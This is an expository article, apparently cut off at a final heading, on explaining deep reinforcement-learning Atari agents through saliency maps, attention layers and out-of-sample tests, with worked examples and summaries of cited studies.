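# Explaining deep reinforcement-learning policies through saliency, attention and memory, and testing the explanations out of sample

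## What a deep Q-network learns and what it means to explain it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and it learns to accumulate reward over time. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable weights, to choose actions based on observations. Since 2013 such networks have learned to play video games from only the screen image and the score. Anyone with access to a trained network can inspect its weights, but nobody can work out the agent's strategy just by reading them. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to recover that strategy by other means. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and finds no agreed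 way of classifying them.

Researchers have used several methods to explain what agents that see images have learned. Saliency maps are pictures that mark the influential parts of the screen. Attention layers show how the network weights parts of its input. Some agents have memories whose entries a decoder can turn back into images. Probes are small classifiers that test what a hidden layer encodes. In a situation the agent never met, an explanation from any of these methods can be wrong even if the agent still plays well, or hold even if the agent plays badly.

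### States, rewards and Q-values

At each step the agent is in a state *s*, takes an action *a* and receives a reward *r*, and the environment moves to a new state *s′*. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The agent discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward *k* steps away by γ^*k*, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Annasamy and Sycara (2019), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, set γ to 0.99 for their Atari agents, so a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight.

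The Q-value Q(*s*, *a*) is the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking action *a* in state *s*. For the best possible policy, Q-values obey a simple identity, the Bellman equation: the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. The right-hand side,

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

is the Bellman target.

Suppose an agent is at a fork, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Going right gives a reward of 5 and ends the game. Going left gives no reward and leads to a room where opening a chest gives 10 and leaving gives 2, and either choice ends the game. In the room, the Q-values are 10 for opening the chest and 2 for leaving. At the fork, the Q-values are 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for going left and 5 for going right, so the best policy goes left, even though only going right gives an immediate reward.

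A learner starts with only rough estimates of these numbers. Suppose it currently estimates left at 6 and the chest at 8. Its target for left is then 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and training moves the estimate from 6 towards 7.2. Once experience has corrected the chest to 10, the target for left rises to 9. Value spreads backwards from the reward one step at a time, and the learner trains on targets computed partly from its own estimates.

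### The standard network

A table with one entry for every state and action would be enough for the fork, but a video game has far too many states, so a deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method with two convolutional layers. The better-known 2015 version has three and, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), learned 49 games.

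The games run on an emulated Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, which produces colour images of 210 by 160 pixels. Preprocessing converts each image to greyscale, shrinks and crops it to 84 by 84 pixels, and then stacks the last four frames, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. The network receives these 28,224 numbers but no list of objects or rules.

A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter responds to one local pattern wherever that pattern occurs. In the three-layer arrangement that Annasamy and Sycara list, the layers apply:

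- 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, in steps of four
- 64 filters of 4 by 4, in steps of two
- 64 filters of 3 by 3, in steps of one.

Without padding at the borders, the picture shrinks to a grid of 20 by 20 cells, then 9 by 9, then 7 by 7. Each cell of the last grid corresponds to a patch of the screen. A fully connected layer, in which every unit takes input from every cell, then condenses the grid into one vector, the embedding (256 numbers in the 2013 network), whose entries no longer correspond to places on the screen. The output layer turns the embedding into one Q-value per action, for between 4 and 18 actions depending on the game. To play, the agent takes the action with the largest Q-value.

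The agent's behaviour depends only on the ranking of its Q-values. If a change to the screen raises the Q-values of left and right from 3 and 2 to 8 and 7, the forecast return rises sharply but the agent still moves left. An explanation of a DQN therefore has to specify whether it is about the forecast or the behaviour. The meaning of the forecast also depends on how rewards were handled in training. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 so that they could use a single learning rate for all games. This removed the difference between large and small rewards, so the learned Q-values are closer to a discounted tally of scoring events than to a forecast of points.

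The agent gathers its own training data by playing. It sometimes acts at random and otherwise takes the action it currently estimates to be best. In the 2013 experiments, the share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% over the first million frames. The agent stores each step (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer, which in those experiments held the most recent million frames. Each update draws 32 stored steps at random, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and a network that learned from them in order would keep fitting whatever had just happened. The update reduces the squared difference between the network's Q-value and the Bellman target. The 2015 version adds a target network, a copy of the weights that stays fixed between occasional updates and supplies the Q-values in the Bellman target.

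Several tests of explanations use actor-critic agents, such as A2C (advantage actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), instead of a DQN. These agents learn a policy directly (the actor) rather than deriving it from Q-values as a DQN does, and they also learn to estimate how good the current state is (the critic).

### The Atari games as a test bed

Most of this work runs on the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets a program play dozens of Atari 2600 games. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) value the games because they are varied, challenging and free of experimenter's bias, since an independent party designed them. Studies often use Ms. Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts; Space Invaders, where a ship shoots at a descending grid of aliens; Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball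 against a wall of bricks; and Amidar, where the player fills in the segments of a grid while enemies patrol it.

The architecture and training procedure are the same for every game, but each game gets its own network. The book *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for one game could not play another well. An explanation of an Atari agent therefore covers a policy for one game, usually in one version of that game. A high score also does not show that the agent plays as a person would. Machado and colleagues point out that in some games an agent can maximise its score by looping through small rewards and ignoring what human players see as the goal. A reader who assumes the agent has human aims may therefore misread a saliency map as evidence of a strategy the agent does not use.

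### Dot-product attention

Some of the networks in this literature contain an attention mechanism, which computes a weighted average and makes its weights available for inspection. It needs a query (a vector that represents what the network is currently processing) and a set of items, each with a key (a vector to compare with the query) and a value (what the item contributes if it matches). The mechanism scores each item by the dot product of query and key, that is, it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

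w_i = exp(q · k_i) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j), and output = Σ_i w_i v_i.

Let the query be (1, 1) and the three keys (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). The scores are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the items' values are 10, 0 and −10, the output is about 5.75.

The example also shows two ways to misread a weight. The middle item receives almost a quarter of the attention but adds nothing to the output, because its value is zero. Doubling the query to (2, 2) keeps its direction but sharpens the weights to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so a peaked attention map may reflect the size of a vector as much as the quality of a match. In an agent that attends to the screen, the items are cells of the convolutional grid. In an agent with a key-value memory, they are stored entries, and the query is the embedding of the current state.

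### Kinds of explanation

Saulières reports that researchers throughout the field distinguish local from global explanations. A local explanation accounts for one choice of action in one state. A global explanation describes the policy as a whole or, in Annasamy and Sycara's wording, the mapping that the network has learned regardless of the input. A saliency map is local because it belongs to a single frame. Researchers often look through many such maps and conclude, for example, that the agent tracks the ball or avoids the ghosts. That conclusion is global, and the researchers infer it from the maps rather than getting it from the method itself.

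A further distinction is between post-hoc explanations, which are derived after training from a network not designed to be explained, and built-in (or intrinsic) ones, which come from the structure of the model itself. The clearest built-in case is a policy that consists of a short list of rules, because the rules are also the explanation. Attention is a weaker case. Its weights enter the computation, so an attention map is not reconstructed afterward, but the vectors they multiply come from convolutional layers as opaque as those of any DQN. The interpretable DQN of Annasamy and Sycara, which reads its Q-values from a key-value memory, offers built-in explanations of both scopes, with attention weights for a single state and images decoded from the memory's keys for the policy as a whole.

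### What counts as out of sample

In supervised learning, which fits a model to labelled examples, researchers routinely set some examples aside, train the model on the rest and then test it on the ones they set aside. Deep reinforcement learning largely developed without this practice. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the Atari benchmarks evaluate a policy on exactly the environment in which it trained.

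In almost all games in the original Atari software, the same actions from the same start always led to the same outcome, so an agent could score well without responding to the screen. Machado and colleagues showed this with the Brute, a deliberately crude algorithm that searches for a good sequence of actions and replays it. In Space Invaders it averaged 1,432 points, against 673 for a DQN. The researchers then introduced "sticky actions", which give the game a one-in-four chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's average fell to 148, while the DQN's was almost unchanged at 687. This shows that the DQN does respond to the screen. But sticky actions keep the agent close to its usual paths, so the result doesn't show how it would perform in a different kind of situation.

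Setting data aside for testing is difficult because the agent's choices determine what data there are. Mnih and colleagues give the example that if an agent's best action is currently to move left, its next training samples will come mostly from the left-hand side of the screen. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) reject the idea of hiding part of the replay buffer from the learning algorithm and testing on that part, because this tests only how well the agent uses the data it has and ignores what exploration failed to reach. An agent could pass such a test while playing well in only a very small part of the game.

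They sort states by how an agent could come to be in them:

- On-policy states are those the trained agent reaches by following its own policy from the start.
- Off-policy states are those it does not reach in this way but some other policy would. An experimenter can produce them by forcing a few random actions, or by handing over control in the middle of a game played by a person or another agent.
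- Unreachable states are legitimate positions that no policy could bring about from the usual start, such as an Amidar board at the opening position with one segment already filled. The experimenter has to edit the game to produce them.

Unreachable states are the safest test of memorisation, because an agent may have visited an off-policy state during training without anyone knowing. However, Witty and colleagues would not expect any agent to cope with random pixels, and they class changes to the rules of the game as transfer to a new task. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, allow larger changes. They test agents on the alternative modes in the original Atari cartridges, some of which alter the speed or number of objects, reasoning that a sound strategy for one mode should carry over to the next. An agent's failure in a faster game is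 weaker evidence of shallow learning than its failure on a board with one segment filled in.

### From explanation to test

Suppose that saliency maps for a Breakout agent are bright around the ball and dark over the bricks. The maps are the explanation, but they don't amount to a claim until a researcher interprets them, for instance as showing that the agent steers by the ball and ignores the bricks. If that claim is right, then in frames nobody has examined, the paddle should move as before when the bricks are hidden but differently when the ball is shifted. To test this prediction, a researcher would make both changes and count how often the agent's action matches it. Researchers who publish saliency maps have seldom done this. The game itself provides part of the test, since one of the Breakout modes that Farebrother and colleagues used hides the bricks until the ball strikes them.

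The result depends on whether the paddle moves as the claim predicts, not on the score. If it does, and the agent loses because good play in the new situation required attention to the bricks, the explanation was right and the policy was poor. If the agent keeps winning but moves in ways the claim ruled out, the explanation was wrong, even though the policy is robust.

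## Computing saliency maps for a trained agent

A saliency map overlays an input frame with estimates of how much each region affects one output number of a trained network. Some methods compute these estimates by working backwards through the weights from the output to the pixels. Others alter part of the frame, run the network again and record how much the output changes. The choice of output matters as much as the choice of method. For a DQN, the output can be the Q-value of the chosen action, all the Q-values together, or the difference between the chosen action's Q-value and those of the other actions. Two maps of the same frame may therefore differ because they were computed for different outputs.

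### Gradient saliency

Early studies of game-playing agents mostly used gradient maps, also known as Jacobian maps. The method treats the network as a linear function in the neighbourhood of the current frame s₀, which Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, write as

Q(s, a) ≈ w · s + b, where w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s₀.

Each entry of w is the rate at which the Q-value changes as one pixel brightens. Computing w takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass of the kind used in training, which is little enough compute to run the method on every frame of a game. The user has to pick the output to differentiate, decide whether to keep the signs or show absolute values, and combine the results for the four stacked frames.

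A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, not how much each pixel contributes to it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that for a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ the gradient map is (w₁, w₂), whatever the input. If the weights are 5 and 1 and the input is (0, 10), the whole output comes from the second pixel, yet the first pixel's value in the map is five times as high. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, object that the combination of pixel changes that raises an output fastest need not look like anything in the game, so the map may describe the network's response to frames that could never occur.

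Researchers have tried to make gradient maps easier to read with methods such as SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the frame. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) used 20 copies in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, so each map took about 20 times as much computation. Saulières reports that several studies have applied Grad-CAM to agents. Grad-CAM carries the gradient back only as far as a convolutional layer, usually the last. It weights each filter's output grid by its gradient, adds the grids and keeps the positive part. In the standard DQN, the last convolutional layer's grid has only 7 by 7 cells, so the map may show that something near the paddle matters without showing whether it is the paddle or the ball beside it.

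### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus and colleagues replaced the infinitesimal change with a visible one. They blend the original frame I with a blurred copy A:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M.

Here ⊙ multiplies images pixel by pixel, and the mask M is a soft spot, close to 1 at the chosen location and fading towards 0 around it, with a standard deviation of five pixels. If the spot covers the ball, the ball turns into a smear and its exact position becomes uncertain. The saliency of that location is half the squared change in the network's outputs:

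S = ½ Σ_a [u_a(I) − u_a(I′)]².

Their agents were actor-critics, so u_a was the actor's score for action a before the softmax. They drew a second map from half the squared change in the critic's value estimate. For a DQN, the Q-values replace u_a. Squaring removes the sign, so the maps do not show whether hiding a region raised or lowered an output.

The method needs 256 extra forward passes per map for frames of 80 by 80 pixels with one spot every five pixels. The user chooses the size and spacing of the spots, the strength of the blur, and whether to blur only the newest frame or the earlier ones too. Finer spots take longer to compute. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) timed the method on DQN agents and found that each map took 2.6 seconds with a radius of three pixels but almost 23 seconds with a radius of one.

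The choice of which frames to blur can change the conclusion. Greydanus and colleagues trained a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent in over 95% of games, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While the ball approached, the saliency map was bright on the agent's paddle and almost dark on the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent was exploiting the deterministic movements of the ball and opponent and had overfitted to that opponent. But the agent had a recurrent memory, and they blurred only the newest frame. The agent could have tracked the ball using earlier positions held in memory, in which case blurring one frame would barely affect its output. The map is consistent with both explanations, which predict different behaviour if the ball changes course unexpectedly.

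### Masking whole objects

Iyer and colleagues score objects instead of pixels. Their program finds the objects by template matching, which slides a small picture of each object across the screen and marks the places that resemble it. It then paints over one object at a time with the background colour, giving an altered state s_o, and computes

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a).

A positive score marks an object whose presence raises the forecast for the chosen action, such as a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man, and a negative score marks one that lowers it, such as a ghost. The researchers count 2k forward passes for k objects, but k + 1 are enough because the intact frame is the same each time. The method needs few passes, but the user has to list the objects, supply the templates and pick a fill colour. Anything missing from the list, such as the displayed score or the shape of a corridor, can't appear on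 the map, however much the network depends on it.

These maps are easier to look at, but they were not easy to use in a study with 40 participants. Each participant watched five-second clips of Ms. Pac-Man and judged whether three frames of object saliency came from the same clip. The frames matched the clip half the time, so guessing would give 50%. Accuracy averaged 61.0%, rising from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second. The task measures how well people can read the maps, which may still misrepresent the network.

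### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) alters nothing in the frame. It starts with an output value and shares it out among the units of the layer below, then shares those amounts out among the layer below that, until it reaches the pixels. If unit j has relevance R_j, unit i in the layer beneath receives

R_i = Σ_j (q_ij / Σ_i′ q_i′j) R_j,

where q_ij measures how much i contributed to j. The fractions for each j add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Under the rule that Beylier and colleagues use for Atari agents, q_ij is the activation of i times the connecting weight if that product is positive, and zero otherwise. Suppose a unit with relevance 6 received inputs of 2, 1 and −1. The first two get 4 and 2, and the third gets nothing.

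This method also takes one forward and one backward pass, but the user needs full access to the weights and activations and must choose a propagation rule for each layer. The rule above removes evidence against an action from the map, while other rules keep these negative contributions. At the first layer, Beylier and colleagues switch to a rule that divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, regardless of pixel brightness.

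An LRP map also depends on the output value it starts from. If the chosen action has a Q-value of 4, LRP distributes those 4 points over the screen. Most of them may reflect how good the position is regardless of the action taken, so the map explains the predicted return and only indirectly the choice of action.

### SARFA and the ranking of actions

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed their method around the choice. They call it SARFA, for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution. It perturbs the frame as before, by a blur or by removing an object, but it scores the result differently. Let â be the action the agent chose in state s, and let s′ be the perturbed state. The first step turns the Q-values into shares with a softmax and records how much of its share the chosen action loses:

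P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ_a exp Q(s, a), and Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â).

This is the specificity term. For relevance, SARFA leaves out â, computes a softmax over the remaining actions before and after the perturbation, and measures how far the two distributions lie apart with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when they are identical. It then sets K = 1/(1 + D), and the saliency is the harmonic mean of the two terms:

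S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

The harmonic mean is small if either term is small, so a patch should score high only if hiding it lowers the agent's preference for the chosen action and barely changes how the other actions compare with one another.

Suppose an agent has Q-values of (4, 3, 1) for three actions and so takes the first. Blurring a patch lowers them to (3, 2, 0). Half the squared change is 0.5 for each action, or 1.5 in total, so the perturbation map marks the patch as salient. But the gaps between the Q-values are unchanged, so the softmax share of the first action stays at 0.71, Δp is 0, and the patch's SARFA saliency is 0. The table adds two other blurs of the same frame that do change the agent's choice.

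| Q-values after the blur | Agent's choice | Half squared change, summed | Drop in Q-value of first action | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 0) | first action, as before | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 3, 1) | second action | 2 | 2 | 0.63 |
| (4, 5, 1) | second action | 2 | 0 | 0.60 |

In the last row, the patch hid something, perhaps a ghost, that had made the second action unattractive. Object saliency is zero because the first action's value is unchanged, even though the agent now chooses a different action. SARFA's score does reflect the change. Puri and colleagues meant the relevance term to lower the scores of patches that mainly affect other actions, but here D is only 0.07, so the reduction is small, which happens to help when predicting behaviour.

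SARFA needs as many forward passes as any other perturbation method, and the user has to make the same choices about patches and fill. Its saliency scores also depend on the scale of the rewards, because a softmax of small numbers is nearly uniform. If all Q-values in the second row were a tenth as large, the agent would still switch actions, but the saliency would fall from 0.63 to 0.09. Researchers therefore have to rescale the Q-values before comparing SARFA maps across games with different reward scales.

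Puri and colleagues' main evidence comes from chess. They gave 40 players fifteen puzzles, with or without a map of the pieces that mattered to the correct move. Players solved 56.67% of the puzzles without a map, 72.41% with SARFA maps, 40.84% with maps made by the formula of Greydanus and colleagues, and 24.60% with maps made by the formula of Iyer and colleagues. So a map that marks the wrong pieces can be worse than none. However, the moves came from Stockfish, a search engine with no learned policy, and the study measured whether the maps helped people find good moves, which a map can do without showing how the program chose its move. For Atari, the paper shows only example frames.

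### A planted hint

It is easier to check whether a saliency map is faithful if you know in advance what the network uses. Greydanus and colleagues therefore added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of every frame, in which one lit position encoded the most probable action of a strong expert agent. They then trained new agents to imitate the expert. For a control group, the hint pixels were random, so those agents had to learn from the game itself. The researchers stopped training after three million frames, when all agents scored at or above human level, and they could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

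The saliency maps differed clearly between the groups in all three games. They were bright on the hint for the hint-trained agents and on the objects in play for the controls. Thirty-one students also watched videos of one Breakout agent from each group and were asked which had the more robust strategy. Without maps, 48.4% picked the hint-trained agent and 35.5% the control. With maps, 25.8% picked the hint-trained agent and 58.1% the control. In each condition, 16.1% could not tell.

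This is good evidence that blurring can expose a blatant shortcut. But the hint was easy to detect because it sat in a fixed place, away from everything else, and contained the whole answer. A shortcut such as the exact position of a brick lies among objects that a sound policy would also use, so a bright spot there would not raise suspicion. The design also assumes that the hint-trained agents relied on the hint. Scrambling the hint during play would test this, since their performance should then drop sharply while the control agents' performance stays about the same.

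### Randomising the weights

The parameter-randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues checks whether a map reflects what a network has learned, without requiring a planted cue. If it does, replacing the trained weights with random ones should change the map. They randomised the weights layer by layer, from the output down to the input, and after each step compared the new map with the original by rank correlation and two measures of visual similarity. In a companion test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

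The networks in these experiments classified images. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, a gradient variant that discards negative signals during the backward pass, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. Maps that multiply the gradient by the pixel value were misleading. Their signs became scrambled almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible because it came from the input. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced pictures much like some saliency maps. A map that neatly outlines the aliens in Space Invaders is therefore weak evidence of what the agent has learned, since those outlines are already in the input.

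Yona and Greenfeld (2021) found in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a method can fail the test because of the images used rather than a flaw in the method. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed when they built pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label.

Huber and colleagues brought the test to game agents. They trained DQNs on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout and randomised their layers for 1,000 states of each game, with five perturbation methods:

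- occlusion, which slides a small patch of uniform colour across the frame and records the drop in the chosen action's Q-value (the formula of Iyer and colleagues, applied to patches)
- the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues
- SARFA
- RISE, which averages the network's output over many random masks
- LIME, which hides random combinations of image segments and fits a simple linear model to the results.

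Most of the maps changed as they should, but those from the blurring method changed little when the output layer, which computes the Q-values, lost its weights. To find the cause, Huber and colleagues modified one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference, but scoring only the chosen action, instead of adding up squared changes over all actions, made the maps far more dependent on the output layer. The weakness therefore lies in the scoring formula, which is easy to fix when applying the method to a DQN. LIME also scored badly on one of the similarity measures, but the reason is probably harmless, since all its maps of a frame share the same segment borders.

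### Uncovering the frame step by step

Randomisation can reveal when a map doesn't depend on the network, but it can't rank the maps that pass. Huber and colleagues ranked them with an insertion test, which starts from a fully masked frame and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, starting with those marked as most salient. If the map is right, the network's output for the original action should recover early, giving a large area under the recovery curve. A deletion test instead masks the most salient pixels first and checks whether that output falls quickly. Huber and colleagues left it out because it is too similar to how perturbation methods build their maps.

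They ran the insertion test with black masks and with random pixel values, and recorded two outputs. They used the Q-value, divided by its value on the intact frame, to measure the forecast, and the advantage (the Q-value minus the value of the state as a whole) to measure the preference for one action. The mean areas for Ms. Pac-Man, with maps of random numbers as a baseline, were as follows:

| Method and its fill | Preference, black test | Preference, random test | Forecast, black test | Forecast, random test |
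|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARFA, black | 1.70 | −0.74 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| SARFA, blur | 0.23 | 1.12 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Occlusion, black | 1.23 | −0.52 | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion, grey | −0.13 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Greydanus and colleagues, blur | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Random map | 0.06 | −0.22 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

SARFA did best on the preference and occlusion on the forecast, as expected from their formulas. Huber and colleagues also noticed that none of the SARFA maps they inspected marked the on-screen score, which the other methods regularly marked. The score shows how well the game is going, which matters much more for the forecast than for the next move.

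But each method did well only when the test masked pixels in a similar way to the method itself. With black fill, SARFA was the best method for preference on the black test but worse than a random map on the random test. With blur, the order reversed. The researchers had tuned each method's settings on this metric, so a lack of tuning doesn't explain the failure. Results also varied by game. LIME led on most measures in Breakout, while in Frostbite and Space Invaders the random map narrowly beat all the tuned methods on preference in the random test. The spread between states was often as large as the mean. Occlusion's 3.08, for example, has a standard deviation of 3.2. A user who wants to know why an agent moved left has some reason to prefer SARFA, but this benchmark doesn't justify trusting any single map.

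### Agreement between methods

Beylier and colleagues compared LRP with gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring on 50 agents for each of three versions of a custom-built Pong. The other three methods all placed more than 60% of their relevance on the background, and LRP placed the largest share on the balls, paddles and scores, so the researchers made LRP their main method. This result shows that LRP maps are tidier, but the experiments with edge detectors suggest that a tidy map is not necessarily faithful. Huber and colleagues also cite earlier tests on image classifiers in which some methods from the same family as LRP hardly depended on the learned weights.

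In Breakout, Beylier and colleagues added up the relevance on each object and found that all four methods (LRP, gradient, SmoothGrad and blurring) assigned a large share to the bricks in DQN agents. Results varied more between methods for the actor-critic agents A2C and PPO. SmoothGrad gave the bricks a higher share than the other methods did, possibly because its noise spreads relevance from the ball to the bricks. Differences between agents under one method therefore seem more reliable than absolute figures, such as a claim that an agent devotes 60% of its attention to the bricks. The methods also measure slightly different things. The LRP profile weights each unit of the last hidden layer by its relevance to the network's output. The gradient, SmoothGrad and blurring maps stop at that hidden layer, so they show what the layer encodes, only part of which may affect the choice of action.

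### Inputs the network never saw

Perturbation methods assume that masking a region removes its information, but the network still receives a full set of pixel values, and training has constrained its outputs only on frames that the game produced. No Atari game shows a smeared ball or a grey square in the middle of a maze, so the output for such a frame depends on how the network extrapolates. In an extreme case, Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes assigned a higher value to a completely masked screen than to the real one. A large change in output may therefore come from the patch's unfamiliar edges and colours rather than from the loss of what it covered.

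Saliency maps can just as easily miss features that matter to the agent. Blurring an empty stretch of black background leaves it black, so its saliency is zero even if the agent moves there because it is empty. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show the importance of an absence and that it treats each feature separately. In the custom Pong of Beylier and colleagues, the opponent's paddle always stays level with the main ball, so a network could read the ball's height from either object. Masking only one leaves the other in view, so the output may hardly change, and both could have low saliency even though the agent depends on that height.

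The fill colour determines what kind of unfamiliar frame the network receives. Painting over a ghost in the corridor's colour produces a scene that could almost occur in play, and the resulting drop in Q-value has a clear meaning, but painting over Ms. Pac-Man herself removes the player from the game. Puri and colleagues rule out the equivalent in chess by never removing a king, but they point out that nothing in their method prevents it from removing the paddle in Pong.

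The insertion test has the same defect because almost every frame between the fully masked screen and the intact one is artificial. This may be why its rankings depend so heavily on the type of mask. Gradients and LRP avoid the problem by running on the intact frame, but they do not directly show what the agent would do if the scene were different. Moving the ball inside the game does show this, on a frame drawn by the game itself. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) used such interventions in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* to test claims researchers had drawn from saliency maps.

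## Building visual attention into the agent

Some researchers have built a weighting of screen regions into the network instead of computing saliency maps for a finished one. They can draw the weights over every frame of a normal game without altering anything, but they still have to find out what the weighted features contain and how later layers use them.

### Soft and hard attention in a DQN

*Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* (Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues, 2015) places attention between the convolutional layers of a DQN and its output. The convolutional layers turn one greyscale frame into a 7 by 7 grid, with a vector of 256 numbers in each cell. A small attention network scores each cell from its vector and the state of an LSTM (long short-term memory, a recurrent layer that carries information from one step to the next). A softmax turns the 49 scores into weights. The weighted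 sum of the vectors goes to the LSTM, whose new state determines the Q-values.

This is soft attention, in which every cell contributes something. In hard attention, the agent uses the weights as probabilities to draw one cell at random, and passes on only that cell's vector. A hard map rules out more, since the other 48 cells contribute nothing at that step, although the LSTM may still hold information it received from them earlier. Hard attention is also more difficult to train because backpropagation can't pass through a random draw. The researchers instead used a noisier method that makes a choice more likely if it led to better returns than expected.

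They compared both versions with a DQN and a recurrent DQN that had an LSTM but no attention. The table shows the best average score each agent reached.

| Agent | Breakout | Seaquest | Space Invaders | Tutankham | Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 241 | 1,284 | 916 | 197 | 1,976 |
| Recurrent DQN | 72 | 1,421 | 571 | 181 | 3,512 |
| Hard attention | 20 | 3,005 | 558 | 128 | 2,510 |
| Soft attention | 11 | 7,263 | 650 | 197 | 5,356 |

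Soft attention multiplied the Seaquest score by more than five but reduced the Breakout score to almost nothing. Attention is probably not the main cause of the Breakout failure, because the recurrent DQN without attention had already lost most of the points. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) later trained a similar attention network using PPO and no LSTM. It scored 601 in Breakout, compared with 618 for the standard network.

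In Seaquest, where a submarine must surface for oxygen, the soft agent's attention was mostly on the oxygen gauge and then moved to the submarine as it rose. In Breakout, its attention followed the path of the ball. Sorokin and colleagues present this as insight into the agent's logic, and the agent may have been tracking the ball. But a reader who saw only the attention map would think the agent played Breakout well, when neither attention agent came close to the DQN's score in that game.

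### Queries from a recurrent core

In the agent of Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, the queries come from the agent's memory, not from the current frame. The agent processes each frame as follows:

- Convolutional layers and a convolutional LSTM turn the colour frame into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. Each cell has a key of 8 numbers and a value of 120.
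- The network appends the same 64 numbers, a fixed code for the cell's position, to both key and value.
- A second LSTM, the recurrent core, produces four queries from its state after the previous step.
- Each query is compared with all 540 keys by dot product and softmax, which gives one attention map and one weighted sum of the values. A query with its map and sum is called a head.
- The four sums and the queries go back to the core, which outputs the action probabilities and a value estimate.

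Summing over the grid discards its layout, so the core depends on the position codes for information about where things are. A query can match content, such as a ghost anywhere in the maze, or position, such as whatever lies just ahead of the car in the racing game Enduro.

Across 57 Atari games, the agent's median score was 407.1% of human level, against 284.5% for a feedforward network without attention. That network also had more convolutional layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. Results varied widely by game. The attention agent scored 1,138.9% in Amidar, where the other network scored 50.9%, but only 12.3% in Chopper Command, where the other scored 5,885.2%. A more controlled experiment on seven games changed only the queries, replacing them with learned constants. The median fell from 541.1% to 274.7%, although the score in Seaquest improved.

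Mott and colleagues found that the attention maps usually highlighted the player, the enemies and the score display. In Ms. Pac-Man, one head's attention moved along the corridors ahead of the player, which they interpret as scanning possible paths. In Space Invaders, attention stayed on spots on both sides of the ship, which they call "tripwires" because the ship dodged when a bullet entered one. If that interpretation is right, the ship should dodge a bullet that an experimenter places inside a tripwire but not one placed just outside it.

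They tested a simpler claim, that the agent attends to enemies and acts on them instead of replaying a memorised pattern. They pasted a fish into the Seaquest image at a time and place where none appears in training. The agent attended to it, moved towards it and fired. Since the fish existed only in the image, the shot had no effect, and the agent turned back and fired again. This is an out-of-sample intervention, but the researchers illustrate it with a single episode, and an agent without attention might have reacted the same way.

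They also tested whether the dim cells of the maps matter by setting every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero in four games. The scores did not fall, so the agents didn't need those cells to play well in these games, though individual actions may still have changed.

### An extra layer in a standard network

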